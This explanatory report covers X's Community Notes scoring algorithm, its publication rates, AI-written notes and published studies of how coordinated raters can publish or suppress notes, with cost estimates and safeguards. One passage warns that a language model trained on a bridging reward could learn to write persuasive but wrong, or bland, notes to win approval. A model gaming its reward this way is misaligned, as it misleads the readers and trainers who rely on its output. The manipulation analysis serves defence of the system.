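Raters can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and the rater intercept i_u is higher for lenient raters. The rater factor f_u is the rater's estimated viewpoint, and the note factor f_n measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of the viewpoint scale. The note intercept i_n is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

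Suppose μ is 0.2, a rater's intercept is 0.1 and a note's intercept is 0.3. If the rater's factor is 0.5 and the note's is 0.6, the predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.9. For an equally lenient rater whose factor is −0.5, the predicted rating is 0.3.

The algorithm finds the factors from the ratings alone, with no information about anyone's politics. It gives similar values to raters who judge the same notes alike. On X the resulting scale corresponds closely to left and right, as Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

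To fit the model, the algorithm looks for the values that minimise

Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · (squared intercepts) + 0.03 · (squared factors)

The last two terms are penalties that keep the estimates small when there is little data. Because intercepts are penalized five times as heavily as factors, the algorithm attributes as much of a note's support as it can to viewpoint and raises the note intercept only for the support that viewpoint doesn't account for.

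Wojcik and colleagues describe the original procedure as follows:

1. Leave out raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
2. Fit the model and give each note a provisional label.
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes scored poorly.
4. Fit the model again. Publish notes with an intercept of at least 0.40 and label those at −0.08 or below "not helpful". The rest "need more ratings".

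In the pilot, the third step removed about half the raters and half the ratings. X's basic rule now also requires a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). X has since added separate models for particular topics and groups of users, as well as safeguards against coordinated rating.

### Why more votes from one side don't help

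Without the penalties, μ and the rater intercepts, scoring a note means finding the best-fitting straight line through a set of points. Each point is a rater, with their factor on the horizontal axis and their rating on the vertical axis. The note factor is the line's slope, and the note intercept is its height at zero, which is the rating it predicts from someone in the middle.

| Raters at +0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | Share who approve | Note intercept | Note factor |
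|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rate 1 | 10 rate 0 | 91% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 rate 1 | 10 rate 0 | 99.9% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 rate 1 | 5 rate 1, 5 rate 0 | 95% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 100 rate 1 | 10 rate 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, 9,900 extra supporters change nothing, because the line already passes through their point. In the third row, five people on the other side change their minds and raise the intercept by 0.25. (These intercepts still include μ, so they aren't comparable with the threshold of 0.40.)

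If nobody at −0.5 rates the note, any line through the point at +0.5 fits equally well, and the penalties determine which one the algorithm chooses. Suppose μ is 0.2 and everyone at +0.5 rates the note 1, so the note's intercept and factor have to account for the remaining 0.8. With raters' positions held fixed, the combination with the smallest total penalty is an intercept of about 0.36 and a note factor of about 0.89. The note fails both tests, and further ratings from the same position barely change the result. If intercepts and factors had equal penalties, the intercept would be 0.64 and the factor 0.32, and the note would pass with support from only one side.

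A note supported by one camp also needs approval from the other. When few people in the other camp have rated it, each of them has a lot of influence. The method works only as well as its estimates of which side each rater is on, and coordinated groups try to exploit this weakness.

### How many notes X publishes

By late January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes and given 126.9 million ratings, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Almost 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had "helpful" status. 4.0% had "not helpful" status, and the remaining 88.1% needed more ratings.

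More recent figures are larger but not directly comparable. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) counts 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes in a snapshot from June 2026, with 10.85% of the notes published. It excludes notes with fewer than five ratings, which raises the published share. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the US think tank R Street Institute, covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X had published about 9.6% of them by the end of that period.

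A note can be marked "Needs more ratings" because too few people have rated it, or because it has plenty of support but only from one side. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty pulling a note's intercept towards zero stays the same size however many ratings the note has, so a handful of favourable ratings may not be enough to overcome it.

This matters most in small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.76% of the Greek notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, about the same as the overall rate, so the low rate came from a shortage of raters rather than a lack of agreement.

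Publication can also be temporary, because the algorithm keeps updating scores as new ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that appeared between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, raters who usually agreed with its author became more supportive and those who usually disagreed became more negative. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

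### Whether bridging selects better notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note the bridging algorithm had chosen were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen under the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. But the team used this survey to pick the best of several candidate algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, although that survey also included notes with scores too low for publication.

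The clearest gain was broader appeal. In the first of these surveys, Republicans rated the bridging algorithm's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three points. But the gap between the parties remained wide. In the later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the notes helpful.

Twitter also ran an experiment on the live site, in which people who saw notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share those posts. This is good evidence that notes work, but the experiment compared notes with no notes, so it can't show that bridging selects better notes than majority voting.

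Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Ten independent evaluators gave the later notes a higher average score, 28.8 against 15.5. With only 80 notes from each period, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The new rule gave fewer notes a definite status.

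Contributors also seem to have changed how they rated. After the switch, their ratings divided less neatly into two opposing camps, though the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Twitter had told raters that majority rule was ending, which may have encouraged them to look beyond their own side. The number of contributors was also growing, so the new rule may not be the only cause, but the pattern held for people who took part in both periods too.

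### Delay and silence on divisive subjects

De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes. They attribute this to the system's openness and to notes that explain a correction instead of just declaring a post false. But they found that the need for agreement makes the system slow, and that it often shows no note on the subjects where false claims do the most harm.

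De la Fuente and colleagues found that half of the published notes they studied appeared more than 15.6 hours after the post. Bertani and colleagues report that reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours, so most sharing is over by then. The R Street Institute found that notes that received a verdict typically got it about six hours after submission. This suggests that much of the delay comes before anyone has written a note, and a faster voting rule wouldn't remove that part.

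After two hurricanes hit the United States in 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about the storms. Only 10% had a published note, and the typical delay was 46 hours. They also reviewed the 25 most-voted notes in a set about the 2024 US elections. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two.

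Publication rates by topic show the same pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to identify the topics of about a fifth of the notes in their dataset.

| Topic | Published | Average size of note factor |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
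| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

A low publication rate may reflect poor notes rather than a flaw in the algorithm, since notes on elections may be worse than notes on scams. To test the algorithm itself, Truong and colleagues simulated notes whose true quality they knew, with raters who were all honest. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of the notes that deserved it. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it failed to publish more than 40% of them in every condition tested, and more than 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. Note quality also varied more in the tests with sparse ratings, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference.

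The simulations also produced errors in the other direction. When notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published should not have been. The exact percentages depend on the simulations' assumptions, but the results show that the formula can work well with complete data and badly with the data a real platform has.

Even a perfect estimate of agreement would not show whether a note is true, because both sides may believe a false claim or one side may reject a true correction. The published notes may still be accurate in practice. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on vaccine misinformation were correct, but they also found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated propaganda sites in notes with "helpful" status.

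### More than one kind of disagreement

The algorithm places every rater on a single scale. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because the pilot had little data and a second scale hardly improved the predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the test on a much larger dataset. The typical error in predicting a new rating was 0.377 with no scale, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three.

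They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations, judging by the topics at its extremes, chiefly COVID and Ukraine. They have firmer evidence that the scale measures a real difference between people. When they estimated people's positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, those positions still helped predict how the same people would rate notes on those topics.

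Many of the notes that X leaves unpublished divide raters on this second scale. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and caused little political division among raters. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

A model with two scales would not by itself get these notes published, because their intercepts are low in both versions. X would also have to decide what counts as bridging. It would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement across both divides, and more if it accepted agreement across either one. Any developer trying to bridge disagreements about chatbot answers would face the same choice, probably with more than two divides.

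### AI-written notes

In 2025 X began to let outside developers submit notes written by AI, with human raters still deciding which ones to publish. R Street Institute found that the monthly number of AI notes rose from 93 in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026. Over seven months, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of all notes. X published 18.0% of these AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

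The comparison favors the AI writers because they can only write about posts that enough users have already flagged as misleading. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. This human rate is about twice what R Street found for human notes in general, so successful notes seem easier to write for the posts that AI writers cover.

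The AI notes were at a disadvantage because most arrived after the human notes and collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had an average intercept of 0.21 and human notes 0.18. A slightly higher share of AI notes reached the publication threshold (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

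Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better with raters of every political leaning, but they estimate the advantage at about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. A higher average rating can therefore come mostly from raters in part of the political spectrum.

R Street found that raters' most common reason for rejecting AI notes was that the note was unnecessary, for example because the post was a joke. It also warned that a few operators, most of them unidentified, were responsible for 13.9% of all published notes. The bridging rule offers some protection against a partisan operator, but much less against one whose errors appeal to both sides.

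### Bridging as a training signal

Bridging can also help decide what an AI system learns. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them through Polis. In this experiment, known as Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers selected statements with broad agreement across opinion groups and trained a model to follow them. They reported that the model did as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less bias across nine social categories.

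They didn't test what hostile voters could have done. Because Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, a coordinated group large enough to count as a separate opinion group could block almost any statement by rejecting it. Forcing through its own statement would be much harder, because the other groups could reject it.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct use, called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a new note. The system would then calculate the note intercept from those predicted ratings and use it as the reward for training a language model to write notes.

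Such a reward can reverse the ranking from ordinary pooling. Suppose 80% of contributors belong to one camp, at +0.5 on the scale, and 20% belong to the other, at −0.5. Response A pleases 95% of the large camp and 20% of the small one, while response B pleases 70% of each. A has the higher ordinary average, 0.80 to 0.70. On the simplified line, the intercept is halfway between the two camps' averages, so B scores higher, 0.70 to 0.575. Adding more accounts to the large camp would raise A's average but not its intercept.

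This is still a proposal. Li and colleagues did not train a model, so they have not measured how well one would perform or resist attack. They warn that a model rewarded for approval across groups could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or bland ones that offend nobody. If a coordinated group made a bad note look popular with both sides, the reward model would learn from that false agreement too.

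Applying the method to chatbots would also require different data. X can estimate raters' viewpoints because many people rate the same notes and X keeps each rater's history. Chatbot users mostly rate answers that nobody else sees. A developer would first have to show the same answers to many identifiable contributors.

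## How coordinated raters can manipulate Community Notes

Bridging-based ranking rewards agreement between opposing sides, so a group that appears to be on both sides can achieve more than a larger group that is plainly on one. X infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, which whoever runs the account controls. One organisation could therefore run some accounts that seem to lean left and others that seem to lean right, then have them all support the same note. The algorithm cannot distinguish this from real agreement between the two sides.

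Selvam and colleagues, who call the result "synthetic consensus", measured how easily a small group could produce it. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author, from Stanford, was an intern on the same team. The paper discloses this conflict of interest. Its main findings reflect badly on the team's product, so bias is less of a concern there than in its claims about X's safeguards, which nobody outside the company has confirmed. The experiments used X's public code and data and changed nothing on the live site.

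### How many ratings a small group needs

The researchers first checked whether accounts could acquire a chosen viewpoint. They simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes. The algorithm placed these accounts at positions from −0.4 to 0.4, while real raters' positions run from about −1 to 1.

They then calculated how many added ratings would lift each note over the publication threshold of 0.40. They used only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

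| Note's starting intercept | Added raters between −0.4 and 0.4 | Added raters between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 ("not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

A handful of accounts can't get a note published if raters have clearly rejected it. Most of the vulnerable notes were near misses, with intercepts between 0.24 and 0.40. Some of these may have deserved publication, since X leaves many good notes unpublished. The figures therefore measure how easily a group can change a note's status, not how many false notes it could publish.

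The number of ratings needed could be lower, because the researchers chose the best rating to add at each step instead of searching for the best combination. It could also be higher, because publication attracts honest raters who may lower a bad note's score again. Most importantly, the calculation covers only the core scoring formula, not the safeguards X has added.

### When a "not helpful" rating raises the score

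The analysis also revealed a flaw that affects honest raters. It is easiest to see on the line fitted to raters' viewpoints and ratings. The line's height at viewpoint zero is the note intercept. Suppose five raters with viewpoints at −0.4 and five at −0.6 all rate a note 1, and an eleventh rater at −1 then joins them.

| Raters | Slope of the line | Height at zero |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 0 | 1 |
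| Plus one at −1 who rates the note 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plus one at −1 who rates the note 0 | 1.39 | 1.67 |

The zero pulls down the left end of the line. The line pivots around the cluster of ten and rises on the other side, where no ratings constrain it. It now predicts that people in the middle, none of whom has rated the note, would like it even more than the original ten did.

These figures again leave out the penalties, which weaken the effect. The effect also occurs only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. Selvam and colleagues think a "not helpful" rating is rarely the best way to raise a note's score. But someone with strong views who sincerely objects to a note may unknowingly help to publish it.

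### What it costs to move one note

The paper estimates the cost of changing one note's status as

c_model + V · A · c_account + V · c_vote

V is the number of ratings needed and A is the number of accounts the attacker must hold for each rating, which is 1 if any account can rate any note. The first term is the cost of software that predicts how the algorithm will score notes, which is close to zero because X publishes its code and data. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, so an account costs about $3 a month. A rating costs about $0.05, based on ten seconds' work at California's minimum wage. For ten ratings, the total is

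0 + 10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50

The paper gives 5 to 15 ratings as typical, which corresponds to a range of about $15 to $46.

These estimates leave out the cost of preparing the accounts. If ten accounts each need 100 earlier ratings, those ratings cost another $50 at the same wage. Accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate, and paying for ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180. The first note could cost around $230 in total. The same accounts could then rate further notes for $0.50 per note until X detected them. These costs alone would not deter a political campaign or a company with a reputation to protect.

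### A hostile share of all raters

Truong and colleagues studied the opposite aim, stopping good notes from appearing. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.84 million ratings spread as unevenly as they are on X. The bad raters rated normally unless a note deserved publication, in which case they swapped "helpful" and "not helpful".

In one version, the bad raters misrated every deserving note they saw, without coordinating. Once they made up about 12% of raters, the system published only undeserving notes. If they misrated only about 70% of the deserving notes they saw, they had to make up more than 20% of raters to cause the same result.

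In the other version, the bad raters targeted only deserving notes from one side of the viewpoint scale. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all of these notes and left the other side's almost untouched. The share of the targeted side's notes that X would publish fell from around 20% to around 1%. Truong and colleagues call these raters coordinated, although the simulated raters share only a target and don't time their ratings or divide up the work.

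The targeted attack probably needs more people because each of them misrates fewer notes. But when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, the share of raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes fell as low as 5% in some conditions.

Controlling a fifth of all raters on X would take roughly 230,000 accounts, since about 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025. The other study's figure of ten ratings is much smaller partly because its attackers want to change a single note rather than suppress half of all good notes. A small group can reach a similar share of the ratings on one note. Ten ratings added to a note that already has 37, the median in Andreou and Sirivianos's dataset, make up 21% of its total.

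### Why the filter for unhelpful raters fails

X filters out raters who often disagree with notes' provisional labels. In the simulations, this filter caught almost all the bad raters while there were few of them, but it stopped working at about the point where the system broke down.

The filter compares raters with a consensus they helped form. When bad raters are rare, a good note still gets a provisional "helpful" label, and their "not helpful" ratings count against them. If there are enough of them, they keep the note below the threshold in the first round, so it has no "helpful" label for their ratings to contradict. A coordinated group gets a high reliability estimate from the Dawid-Skene method in much the same way.

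Raters with a narrow target are even harder to catch, because most of their record is honest. Someone who has rated 30 notes with a provisional status and lied about eight of them still matches the consensus 73% of the time, above the cut-off of about two-thirds. In the simulations of targeted attacks, most of the raters that the filter removed were honest, even when it also caught many of the bad ones. Switching the filter off hardly changed the results.

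The simulation tests the scoring formula, the basic publication rule and this filter. It leaves out X's detection of correlated raters, its requirement for minimum support from both sides, its check on the most active raters and its comparison with solicited ratings. The thresholds of 12% and 20% therefore apply only to the core algorithm, and the live system may tolerate more. The simulated raters also had only one dimension of bias, as the formula assumes. Real disagreements may involve more, which could make the algorithm's task harder.

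### Removing a note is easier than publishing one

A group from a single camp can remove a note without disguising its views, but to publish one it has to look like two opposing camps. Suppose ten raters at +0.5 and ten at −0.5 all rate a note 1, so the line is flat at a height of 1. Ten more people at +0.5 then rate it 0, which lowers the average on that side to 0.5 and the line's height at zero to 0.75.

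One camp can do only so much this way, since the height in this example can't fall below 0.5 however many people join. But published notes often score only slightly above the threshold, and Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of ratings could push many of them below 0.40. The two best-documented campaigns against Community Notes both tried to get notes removed.

The first took place during the 2024 UK general election. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, identified five accounts working together to protect posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by other Conservative Party accounts and candidates. The accounts often submitted notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. They also rated 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts as unhelpful. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. The campaign covered 84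 posts, and an unusually high proportion of the notes on them lost their "helpful" status.

The identical text and the timing are good evidence of coordination, but Indicator reports that it is unclear who ran the accounts. The group's arguments were not always wrong, so some of the notes it opposed may have been poor.

The loss of status also does not prove that the five accounts caused it. A prime minister's election posts attract many partisan raters who would reject a correction without encouragement. Published notes from the same period averaged 183 ratings, so five ratings would be less than 3% of the total. Five ratings could still remove a note that was barely above the threshold. Since X publishes its code and ratings, researchers could test this by rerunning the algorithm without the five accounts and counting how many notes regain their status.

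*Get Noted* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review investigation, describes a campaign that used real followers instead of a few dedicated accounts. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate a note on one of its X posts as unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after the post appeared, and it lost that status after about 24 hours. The investigators found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. Phone checks do not prevent such a campaign, because each account may belong to a different person. It is hard to establish how many subscribers were eligible to rate notes or did as asked.

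### How often notes lose their status anyway

In the study by Chuai and colleagues, 30.2% of published notes later disappeared, so a note's disappearance alone doesn't show that a campaign removed it. Notes on posts by verified users, older accounts and accounts with many followers were especially likely to disappear, so notes on a party leader's posts would be at above-average risk even without a campaign.

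Publishing a note brings in new raters. The number of ratings rose by 39.3% immediately after a note appeared. The increase was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for those that stayed. Most of the new ratings were favourable.

To test whether raters who usually disagreed with a note's author caused the losses, Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ratings those raters gave after the note was published. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that partisan or strategic rating explains the losses better than poor note quality does. But removing critics' ratings will usually raise a note's score whether or not the critics were right, so this test can't establish their motives. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

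The losses matter less if they come after most people have seen the post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) followed 6,757 posts for 48 hours after each first received a "helpful" note. The note kept its status throughout on 79.4% of them. The remaining 20.6% is lower than 30.2% partly because the study covers only two days and counts posts instead of notes. When a status did change, it typically did so after 15.5 hours, and 93.4% of all views in the two days came while a note was showing, so preventing a note from appearing does more damage than removing it a day later.

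Raters who vote along party lines can keep accurate notes from being published without coordinating, and the scoring formula can't easily distinguish their ratings from organised suppression. In June 2026, a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had updated his total a minute after his rivals' totals, and he had received 21,870 votes across the two updates. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that people and AI systems wrote more than 50 notes with the correct figures. X published none of them, although they had plenty of ratings.

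### What X's safeguards cost

X looks for groups of raters whose behaviour is too closely correlated. It then either discards their ratings or recalculates scores without them to find notes that depend on the group. Social Media Today reports that X later extended the method to coordination between people who write notes and people who rate them. This safeguard is the best suited to synthetic consensus, because accounts that support one note after another leave a visible pattern. A group that uses its accounts only once leaves a much weaker pattern, but it has to get new accounts every time. The method may also exclude ratings from honest people who follow the same subjects and share the same views.

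Another check recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, or about 1,150 people based on June 2025 figures. If the score drops too far, the note has to collect more ratings before X publishes it. This limits the influence of a few very active accounts, but it would miss a new group of ten raters. It can also delay notes that depend on ratings from the most dedicated volunteers.

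X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint scale. A note with support from only one side will fail this test even if the line-fitting happens to give it a high score. The test does little against synthetic consensus, because those accounts are already on both sides. Its downside is greatest in small languages and on specialist subjects, where four supporters of a good note may be hard to find on one of the sides.

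Outside researchers have proposed estimating the quality of each rater's judgment within the scoring model. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested this on real data by corrupting the ratings of some of the 172,780 people with at least 50 ratings each. A third of the corrupted raters voted by ideology, a third voted at random and a third rated every note helpful. With 1,000 corrupted raters, the model gave them an average quality of about 0.48, compared with 1.00 for honest raters. It scored a randomly chosen honest rater above a randomly chosen corrupted one 96% of the time. The corrupted raters used these crude strategies on every note, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect accounts that rate sensibly until they reach their target.

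Simpler measures would also make an attack harder, but each has a drawback. Stricter identity checks shut out legitimate contributors. CAPTCHAs slow down honest raters as well as automated ones. A higher publication threshold reduces the number of notes and delays them. Adding dimensions to the viewpoint scale might make the algorithm favour agreement between people who differ over tone or humour instead of politics. X could make scores harder to predict by withholding its code and data, which it now releases with a 48-hour delay for ratings. But outsiders could then no longer check the system, and neither manipulation study could have been done in its present form without the released code and data.

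### Asking contributors instead of waiting for them

Most of these attacks depend on contributors being able to choose which notes they rate. Selvam and colleagues therefore propose comparing a note's overall score with its score among a random sample of contributors. If X asked 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker who wanted ten accounts in the sample would need about 1,000 accounts. In the cost formula, A rises from 1 to 100, which raises the estimated cost for one note from about $30 to about $3,000.

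X has introduced a version of this check. Anyone eligible can still rate any note, but X also calculates a second score using only ratings it solicited through notifications or a feed of notes that need help. If the two scores differ too much, the note does not appear. The 1% rate is an illustration, and the paper does not report what rate X achieves or how many manipulated notes the check has stopped. The hundredfold increase assumes that attackers can't influence which contributors X asks for ratings.

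According to the paper, this makes attacks harder without excluding contributors or slowing down decisions. That seems right for notes with hundreds of raters. But notes in Greek get a median of 19 ratings, and only a few of those may come from people whom X asked to rate the note. X then has to rely on a very small sample or wait for more replies. Waiting would add to the median of 6.2 hours that successful notes already take, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025).

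The comparison with solicited ratings can block a note that has too much support, but it can't restore one that a hostile group has voted down. The same is true of the check on active raters and the minimum support from each side. Discarding correlated ratings can help in both cases. X also locks a note's status after two weeks, and it makes some published notes harder to remove by waiting until their score falls below 0.39 instead of 0.40, though a few ratings could overcome that margin.

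Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes published from one side. This could expose a large campaign, but only if X knows which side each note belongs to. The algorithm's estimates of that become less accurate during an attack, so X would need another way to classify the notes.
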